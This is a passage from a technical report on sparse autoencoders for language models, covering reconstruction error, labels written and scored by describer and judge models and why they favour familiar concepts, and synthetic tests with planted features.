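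$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} - Px \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2},$$

the share of the variation that neither the autoencoder nor the linear map captures. (The regressions also include a constant offset, which the formula omits.)

The two invented dictionaries from the start of this report have almost entirely linear errors. Dictionary A lacks a latent for "down", and the best linear map with an offset predicts 98% of the variation in its error. Dictionary B halves every value, so its error is exactly half the activation and the map predicts all of it. Linear error can therefore come from a missing feature or from shrinkage. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage in the real dictionaries and found that the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage alone would make the predicted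 error point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1, but the measured cosine was about 0.5.

In the middle layers (layer 12 of the smaller Gemma and layer 20 of the larger), $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ hardly changed with the number of latents at a fixed $L_0$. $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is roughly the FVU multiplied by $1 - R^2$, so it stays at 0.15 if, for example, a larger dictionary lowers the FVU from 0.30 to 0.20 while $R^2$ falls from 50% to 25%. Nearly all the improvement from adding latents was a reduction in linear error. In the other layers tested, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but this result is less certain because few autoencoders were available for those layers.

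### What each part might contain

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features, with strengths $w_i$ and directions $y_i$, plus some dense remainder. The dictionary covers the $m$ most common features and gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong, as $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. The error is then

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{features without a latent}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the autoencoder}}.$$

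They propose that the linear error is mostly missing features and a dense remainder, and that the autoencoder itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. If they are right, omitted concepts are in the linear error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. Much of the nonlinear error, which persists, would be distortion of features the dictionary already has.

They tested this reading on artificial data with known answers. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as if they were activations, then deleted latents and added noise, either to these activations or to the new reconstructions. Their estimates of the dense remainder and the introduced error correlated with the amounts they had added, at 0.98 and 0.90. The method broke down when they built the activations from random directions instead of real latents. Its estimates therefore depend on the assumption that a model's missing features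 are arranged much like the ones the autoencoder found.

Three further comparisons suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. Its squared length was noticeably harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues also took one Gemma dictionary whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new autoencoder on each half. The new autoencoders left about 0.59 of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear half and about 0.54 for the linear half. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict where the latents fire. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points worse for the nonlinear half.

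These are differences of degree, and the last two come from a single dictionary. The autoencoder explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some regularity, and the autoencoder's latents were almost as easy to label as the others. The labeling test also can't reliably separate machine-only concepts from noise, because a latent for a concept that Llama has no words for would score poorly, as would a latent that responds to noise.

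The sample is too small to support conclusions about very rare features. A feature present on one token in ten million has only about a 2% chance of appearing among 247,000 tokens, so the regressions could not learn its direction. If such a feature did appear, its contribution might be counted as linear or nonlinear, depending on how much it overlapped with more common features. The split describes the error on typical tokens and is little evidence about the dark matter Olah had in mind.

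Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of dictionaries at layer 20 of the larger Gemma, Engels and colleagues predicted each token's squared error in the larger dictionary well by multiplying its squared error in the smaller one by a constant that was the same for all tokens. When they split the error into linear and nonlinear parts for a sample of tokens, the linear part shrank with dictionary width while the nonlinear part stayed about the same on each token. If a few missing features caused most of a token's error, a dictionary that gained latents for them should improve sharply on that token and leave others unchanged. Because errors instead scaled by a similar factor across tokens, a few missing features per token are unlikely to be the main source of error, though they could still cause most of the error on a few tokens without affecting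 the fit much.

Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. They kept the same dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good sparse code one latent at a time. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They had more success with autoencoders trained on the components that feed into the layer. The outputs of these autoencoders predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so at least some of that error reflects things that other dictionaries represent.

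### Curved activations and the floor

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) connect the floor with the shape of the activations. Gao and colleagues had fitted their law at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted it at each of the 68 layers of the two Gemma models, using all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for those layers. They also estimated each layer's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which an activation can vary locally, and its curvature, which measures how far neighboring activations depart from a flat surface.

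Error fell more slowly with width in layers that were more curved. For the larger Gemma, curvature alone predicted the exponent of a layer held out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Because curvature changes with depth, a second test held out blocks of neighboring layers and compared these predictions with those of formulas that used depth alone. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, higher than any formula based on depth.

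Intrinsic dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial shapes in which the two properties varied separately. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature for 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained in the largest dictionary (51%, against 23% for intrinsic dimension). The autoencoders rebuilt flat shapes almost perfectly.

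The reason is that a combination of $k$ latents always lies in a flat subspace. A curve of radius $r$ bends away from any flat approximation by about $s^2/2r$ at a distance $s$ from the point of contact. As with the circle in the previous section, more latents reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. On this account, part of the floor comes from features that the dictionary represents coarsely. For instance, a dictionary might register the decade of a date but lose some of the information about the year. The lost information could easily be something people already know.

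The evidence for a floor in real models is still limited. Only six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate one. Among these, the more curved, higher-dimensional layers had higher floors, which Zaher and colleagues call suggestive. The Gemma Scope autoencoders' training time also varied with their width, which could affect the exponents.

### One direction can hide the rest

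An SAE can have a low FVU while leaving most of the interesting variation unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) attributes this to *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first in a passage. These values can be mostly independent of the input, and they increase attention to the tokens where they appear. They were the main reason that one direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

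If that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where $\text{FVU}_1$ applies to the dominant direction and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ to everything else. Autoencoders rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the reported FVU is too low by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining content unexplained. For a search for unknown concepts, the content figure is the relevant one.

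This problem barely affects the measurements by Engels and colleagues. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the content FVU is only 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU. The content FVU is about twice the total in the newer Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the total in a collection for Qwen models. The Qwen gap almost disappears if the most extreme activations are left out.

The dominant direction also distorts attempts to find the most important latents. Delisle and Tan removed one latent at a time and ranked the latents by how much each removal worsened the model's predictions. They then trained more autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another run. Many of these latents point partly along the dominant direction, and each run represents that direction with a different group of latents whose other components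 cancel out. Removing one latent disrupts the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so the latent looks important.

Searching the top of such a ranking for concepts that only the machine has would mostly turn up artifacts of training. In these models, a latent with no sensible label and a large effect on the output would be a poor candidate for a machine-only concept.

Delisle and Tan address the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell in every model, with the largest drop, 33.9%, in Qwen-2.5-7B. Engels and colleagues had suggested a similar design, in which a small dense channel carries the directions that sparse latents handle badly.

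Even with the remedy, however, only 44% to 68% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred between runs. Whether a particular feature gets its own latent therefore depends partly on chance. It would make sense to look for a concept in a few dictionaries trained on the same model before concluding that a dictionary cannot represent it.

Some latents fire on most tokens, which seems at odds with sparsity. The derivation in the previous section allows for such *dense latents* if the feature is strong enough. Delisle and Tan cite work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope with opposite directions, aligned with the dominant direction. Sun and colleagues describe dense latents in their title as "features, not bugs". Dense latents are a problem more for labeling than for omission, because the few passages where a latent is most active are a poor guide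 to what it represents if it is active almost everywhere.

Whether an error is small also depends on the units. A language model's last step, the readout, multiplies the activation by a matrix to score each possible next token. It may amplify one direction a hundred times as much as another. Equal activation errors in those two directions would then cause squared errors in the scores that differ by a factor of 10,000, although an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activations is penalized equally for both.

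Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, compared autoencoders trained on the scores with others trained after removing this amplification. Both had the same information. On artificial data with known features, removing the amplification raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the features in the amplified space, removing it made recovery worse. The best choice of units therefore depends on the model, and researchers don't know which choice suits the features they haven't found.

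### What the model loses without the error

A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the model continue, as Gao and colleagues did with their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by a common measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the activation to zero. But zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well by this measure. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare the result with models trained with less computing power. GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

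This may be the most suggestive number for the omission claim, because superhuman knowledge would be among the things a strong model knows and a weaker one doesn't. But it doesn't show that the error contains what GPT-4 learned in the last 90% of its training, since small distortions spread over everything a stronger model knows could reduce its performance by the same amount. The comparison also measures only average prediction on ordinary text, with no breakdown by skill.

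Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back separately at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes predictions worse. This is still compatible with their view that the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error, since adding that error back would cancel the autoencoder's distortions.

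Engels and colleagues recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The increase in loss could be several times as large, according to Zaher and colleagues. This looked like evidence that autoencoders systematically lose something the model relies on.

The result depends on how the random direction is chosen. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random mostly points where they vary little. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) found that GPT-2's output responds sooner to a push along the difference between two real activations than to a push in a random direction. Lee (2024) later pointed out a flaw in that baseline, which subtracts the original activation.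 In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced it with one that does not use the original activation, and the autoencoder errors no longer had an unusually large effect. This removes the evidence that the errors are especially harmful in GPT-2, but leaves open whether they contain information that matters, because the model also responds to the fairer perturbations.

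A dictionary can omit something that barely changes the variance explained but still affects the model's output. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the small model Qwen3-1.7B with an $L_0$ (number of active latents) of 80 or 160. The higher setting made little difference to the variance explained, but the model generally predicted text better from the reconstructions.

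How latents combine seems to matter too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones made by adding latents together. Real activations sat on a plateau, where small changes hardly affected the output, but the artificial ones did not, even when they matched several statistics of real combinations. So the list of latents leaves out something about how the model uses them together. This is consistent with a model's advantage lying in a new combination of ordinary concepts, though the experiment did not test for one.

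The error is also a practical problem in *circuit tracing*, where researchers map how latents in one layer influence latents in later layers and finally the output. The latents don't account for the whole computation, so the map includes *error nodes* for the unexplained remainder, and any explanation that runs through one has a gap at that point. Engels and colleagues describe these error terms as large and say they complicate the interpretation of circuits.

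The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in the smaller Gemma 2 model that matches a verb to its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Removing the error nodes eliminated the model's performance on this task, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the later-middle layers fully recovered it. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain partly computed features that the model finishes computing in a later layer.

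If so, a concept missing from one layer's dictionary may have a good latent a few layers later. The example also shows that a model can depend on information in the error even for a task as familiar as subject–verb agreement. A model's need for the error to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that it uses a concept that people lack, unless the same model can do without the error on problems that people find easy.

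None of these studies makes that comparison, and none has identified a concept in the error that is unknown to people. Most use general text and models that do not outperform experts in any field tested. Researchers could adapt the second-stage autoencoder that Engels and colleagues trained on the linear error to search for such concepts. They could train one on a model's activations in a field where the model beats specialists, then test whether adding the autoencoder's latents back restores the answers that only the model gets right.

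## How labels are written and scored, and why familiar ideas win

A concept can have its own latent and still go unnoticed, because people usually search a dictionary by reading its labels. Language models first wrote such labels for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then predict the neuron's activity from the label alone. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons, and for more than 1,000 of them the correlation between predicted and actual activity was at least 0.8. OpenAI didn't find most of these neurons very interesting, and it found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. It also warned that some neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". A model labeling such a neuron still has to write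 a label, and each step of the procedure favors a familiar one.

### From passages to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure for sparse autoencoders. They ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and gave the passages to a *describer*, the language model that writes the label (here, Llama 3.1 70B). Labeling a million latents this way costs about $200.

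In the Gemma dictionaries with 131,000 latents, about 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times in those 10 million tokens, and half of these never fired. A concept that was almost too rare to get its own latent may therefore have too few passages for a good label.

The choice of passages also biases the labels. When the describer was given only the passages where a latent was most active, it wrote short, specific labels that fit those passages well but often missed the latent's weaker activity. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, some labels were too broad to mean much. If a latent is most active where an unfamiliar concept coincides with a familiar one, a label based only on the strongest passages will probably name only the familiar one. Paulo and colleagues also expect their method to do badly on latents that depend on text longer than its 32-token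 passages. A flaw in a long proof, for example, would not fit in a passage that short.

Under the prompt's instructions, the describer writes a concise description of what the examples have in common and needn't mention uninformative ones. This helps keep noise out of the labels, but it also lets the describer ignore any passage that doesn't fit a familiar idea. Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to reward brevity in future scores. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that language models often write overly broad or generic descriptions anyway.

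### How a judge scores the label

A second language model, the *judge*, tests the label. It may be the same model as the describer, and it sees the label but not the latent's real activity. Four kinds of score are common:

| Score | What the judge does | How a familiar but wrong label can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the latent | The passages where the latent is silent mostly have nothing to do with the label |
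| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent | The label names the right words but misses the context that matters |
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent is on each token | The test uses the strongest passages and a few random ones, so near misses hardly ever appear |
| Intervention | Reads text that the model wrote while researchers changed the latent's activity, and estimates how likely the label is | The label describes a visible side effect |

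Simulation is the original method, and Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that use it. They object that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label. Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing, which are at least five times cheaper and include passages where the latent does not activate. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fit particular passages, and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore reflect people's judgments at least moderately, but those judgments are a poor standard for a concept people don't have.

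Intervention scoring could be the most useful method for a model that outperforms its judge. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. They argue that describing a latent's inputs means approximating everything the model has computed up to that point, which may be hard when the model is very capable and the task is difficult. The latent's effect on the output may still be simple. But describing that effect can leave the concept unexplained. If a latent in a chess model makes a certain rook move more likely, a label describing this effect is accurate but doesn't explain why the move is good.

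Scores for individual latents are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 latents in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then repeated the scoring with different random draws of passages from the same text. Stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in Pythia and 7% in Apertus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. The test text was only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so larger samples might give steadier results. For now, anyone who treats a low score from one draw as a sign of an unfamiliar concept is relying mostly on noise.

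In that study, Gemini Flash, a Google model, both wrote and judged the labels. Having GPT-4o-mini write them instead changed the latents' relative detection scores much less than drawing a new sample of passages did. This is some evidence that a judge doesn't simply favor its own phrasing, but both models learned their vocabulary from human text, so the comparison can't reveal a concept that neither has a word for.

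### A chess latent labeled "space advantage"

In a made-up example, a latent in a chess model fires on 1,000 positions. In 800 of them, one side has a space advantage (it controls more of the board), an idea familiar to any serious player. In the other 200, neither side does. The describer labels the latent "space advantage" whether it sees a random sample or the strongest activations. In a random sample of 40 positions, about eight won't fit the label, but the describer's instructions let it ignore them. If it instead sees the 40 positions on which the latent fires most strongly, and the latent happens to fire more weakly on the exceptions, it may see none of them.

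The score averages the share of firing positions that the judge accepts and the share of silent positions (the *negatives*) that it rejects. Suppose the judge recognizes a space advantage perfectly and 10% of random positions show one.

| Label and negatives | Firing positions accepted | Negatives rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Space advantage", random negatives | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| "Space advantage", negatives that all show one | 80% | 0% | 0.40 |
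| A correct description that the judge understands poorly, random negatives | 65% | 95% | 0.80 |

The familiar label scores well when the negatives are random, but it scores below chance when they all show a space advantage, because the judge then accepts every position where the latent is inactive. A better describer would not be enough, as the last row shows. Even with an exact description of what the latent responds to, a judge with a weak grasp of the idea would apply the description badly, and the familiar label would score 0.05 higher.

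The 200 exceptions may hold the new content, since the latent responds to whatever they share with the other 800 positions. They may also be noise, and none of these scores distinguishes the two cases.

An average of two shares also doesn't account for how rarely a latent fires. Suppose the 1,000 positions come from a collection of a million. About 100,000 of the others also show a space advantage, so the label predicts activity on roughly 100,700 positions, but the latent fires on only 800 of them. More than 99% of the label's predictions of activity are therefore wrong, even though it scores 0.85.

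Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" got a high score. They wanted to measure how often labels are too broad in this way, but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Audits of labels for neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of OpenAI's best labels for GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that each label should cover, put them into sentences, and ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on 64% of these. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which each neuron fired, and the labels covered only half of them. Among these 300 labels, a higher OpenAI score did not predict a more accurate label, as the correlation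 between the score and the researchers' combined measure of accuracy was −0.1.

The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The wrong half of this label lowers the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.05%.

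Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their labels implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made such swaps in tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, on groups of neurons chosen by label score. Except for numbers, the swaps worked about as rarely as swaps on randomly chosen neurons. Swaps on neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words worked much more often, so the tasks could show an effect.

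These error rates don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some of the exceptions that Huang and colleagues print look like examples of this. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The audit therefore shows that a bad label can still score high, but it gives little reason to think that an unfamiliar concept explains the mismatch. The labels' loose wording also made them hard to test, since more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to".

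The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can easily suggest a theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated this neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences they were about dated historical events, and in a set of novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw the results from only one of these sets would have labelled the neuron with confidence.

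The researchers then looked for patterns without knowing whether they were reading the ten strongest sentences for some direction or ten random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of neurons and for 82% of directions chosen at random, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets, so the choice of text affects which familiar idea ends up in the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these patterns partly by the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction resemble one another. A shared theme among the top passages is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

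### Latents that stay silent where the label applies

Anthropic found a similar mismatch in latents from Claude 3 Sonnet that its researchers had picked out as clear examples. Earlier, they had mostly checked specificity, whether the concept is present when the latent fires. In its July 2024 notes, Anthropic reported a test of *sensitivity*, whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rated how relevant each concept was to the snippet, from 0 to 10. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent, so the test covered only the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

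All three latents did not fire on most of the snippets that contained their concept, even highly relevant ones. The brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibers from growing, and the tourist attractions latent missed a description of Angkor Wat. The test was lenient, since firing on any one token of a snippet counted as a detection. Some other latents were more sensitive, but they often corresponded to something else. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people.

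In the chess example, these labels would fit the positions where the latent fires but fail on the many others that show a space advantage. The latents represent something narrower than their labels, and nobody has worked out what determines when they fire. The explanation may be mundane, with several latents dividing up a topic that people think of as one. The researchers found other latents that seemed to cover some of the gaps, including one that fires very close to the word "brain". But they could not account for every clear instance this way, and they mention Olah's dark matter as the worst case. This result is preliminary, like the rest of the notes, and concerns three latents.

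Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, gave labels a much harder test by running a model on activations predicted from them. They trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a model component's output from its input, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. A describer wrote a one-sentence label for each latent. Llama 3 8B then read each label with a piece of text and predicted how active the latent would be, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions.

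Pythia's predictions became about as bad as if the researchers had set the component's output to zero. They should have changed little if the labels had captured what the latents represent. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results. The main reason was that too many silent latents were predicted to be active. On average, the predictions made from the labels correctly left about 80% of the silent latents off. But each token has more than 32,000 silent latents, so this meant about 6,500 false activations against 32 real ones. Even at 99%, there would be about ten false activations for every real one.

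Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be, but that also removed many correct activations. The result above includes this correction, and the model did even worse without it. They conclude that the labels need more detail. Part of the fault may lie with the small model that had to apply the labels, and the experiment doesn't separate its mistakes from theirs. Whatever the labels leave out could also be ordinary. The experiment does show that a plausible one-sentence description can miss much of a latent's behavior, even in a small model without superhuman knowledge.

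### One label for 101 latents

Several latents can also share a label, which is called *descriptive collision*. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often this happens among 722 latents that experts labeled by hand for an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

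To summarize the loss, McCann treats the label as a clue to which latent someone has picked at random. Identifying one latent among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. If $n_a$ latents share label $a$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\,\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits},$$

where $F$ is the latent and $A$ its label. This is as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

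The experts' notes include details that the labels omit. Notes on the "plural nouns" latents record that some fire in algebra or scientific writing, and that others predict particular verb forms such as "are" and "were". Across the corpus, 70 latents have notes, and 39 of the notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". In these cases a person noticed that the latent was more specific than its label, and anyone who reads only the label misses this. But the experts could easily put the missing detail into ordinary words, so the notes are better evidence for longer labels than for hidden concepts that only the machine has.

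McCann's numbers need some caution. He is an independent researcher who worked alone, and his counts don't quite add up: 470 labels for Gemma 2 2B and 277 for Pythia 70M, minus one duplicate, make 746. The original project studied tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, so it was bound to find many latents for plural nouns. The latents also come from 18 places in the two models. McCann acknowledges that a model may carry the same information from layer to layer, in which case several latents deserve the same label.

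He tested no machine-written labels, though he expects them to collide more often. They might collide less by his measure, which counts only identical wording. The labels that Paulo and colleagues print are whole phrases, such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", and a describer will rarely write the same one twice. But two differently worded labels can still be equally vague. There is some sign of this in a larger model, Llama 3.1. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that its thematically similar latents were difficult to tell apart.

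The usual scoring methods can't detect the problem, because they test each label against one latent at a time. Two latents that fire on the same test passages and share a label get the same score. McCann also cites work in which labels for networks with random weights scored about as well as labels for trained ones, so a good score is limited evidence that a label describes something the model has learned.

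### Harder tests for a label

Most proposed repairs change which passages are used as examples where the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues had already said that the choice of these passages needed more work. McCann reports that Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed *hard negatives*, which resemble the activating passages in meaning but don't activate the latent. In the chess example, these are the positions with a space advantage where the latent is inactive, and they lower the score from 0.85 to 0.40. Researchers can find hard negatives without knowing what the latent represents, by searching for passages that fit the suspect label and keeping those where the latent is inactive.

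McCann's proposal, *discrimination scoring*, compares latents with one another. It takes the $k$ latents that most often fire on the same texts as latent $f$. For each of these neighbors $g$, it pairs a text $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires with a text $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires. The judge $J$ reads the label $E(f)$ and estimates how likely each text is to activate the latent:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big].$$

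A label that describes both latents equally well scores about 0.5.

Suppose the chess dictionary also has a latent that fires on every position with a space advantage. The positions where only the first latent fires are the 200 exceptions, and the positions where only its neighbor fires all show a space advantage. A judge given the label "space advantage" will choose the wrong position every time, so the label scores 0. A search for mislabeled concepts needs a test like this, which shows the judge the exceptions. But McCann has not run it, and he estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score. A low score could also mean that the two latents are redundant, or that the texts on which they differ are noise.

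He also suggests a fix that takes less computation, which is to divide the detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This penalizes accurate labels when latents are redundant, and a describer could avoid the penalty by changing a word in the label.

Hard negatives and discrimination scoring can show that a label is wrong, but they don't provide a better one. Paulo and Belrose suggest improving the labels themselves by showing the describer pairs of very similar latents and asking for the difference. This should help when the difference is "in algebra" or "before *are*". If the difference is an idea that the describer doesn't have, it can at best report that it found no pattern. In that case, a longer explanation or a newly coined word might work better than a label.

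### Can a vague label be good enough?

A wrong label can still be useful if it leads someone to the right examples. Huang and colleagues, who found many errors, grant that labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses about a model. A chess expert who opens the "space advantage" latent would see the positions and might notice that some of them show no space advantage.

McCann's figures partly support this. A label narrows 722 latents down to about seven, which someone could easily inspect. A larger dictionary would leave more to inspect. If labels supplied the same 70% of the information in a dictionary of a million latents, about 60 candidates would remain, though nobody has measured whether that percentage holds. The expert would also need a reason to open those latents, and someone looking for new ideas in chess has little reason to click on one labeled "space advantage".

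Some evidence suggests that examples can work without a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people four passages that activate a latent and one "intruder" that activates other latents but not this one. People picked out the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the latent's strongest activity. One latent in three scored above 80%. The participants were the researchers themselves, the model was small (135 million parameters), and an intruder chosen this way is often about a different subject. In the chess example, someone who had noticed only the familiar idea could easily spot an intruder with no space advantage.

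Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can make this distinction, whether or not they can explain it, so human judgment is still the standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did worse than people on the same test. The researchers call this good news because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. In a model that outperforms people, a latent whose examples only a stronger judge could sort would be one of the most interesting, but this definition would count it as uninterpretable.

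## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't count the ones a sparse autoencoder misses or check a label against the truth. Instead, they have looked for cases where they know the answer. They have built artificial activations from features they chose, studied models trained on board games, tested latents on the spelling of words, and labeled the latents of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

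### Artificial activations with planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each, using 3,200 random directions as the features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features at random strengths. They trained autoencoders under ideal conditions, with one latent for each feature and an $L_0$ of 20. The designs were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activation on its own). They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

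When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues then varied the frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

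This is clean evidence that rarity alone can cause a dictionary to miss features, because every feature's strengths came from the same distribution. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can miss the other 92% and still appear to perform reasonably well.

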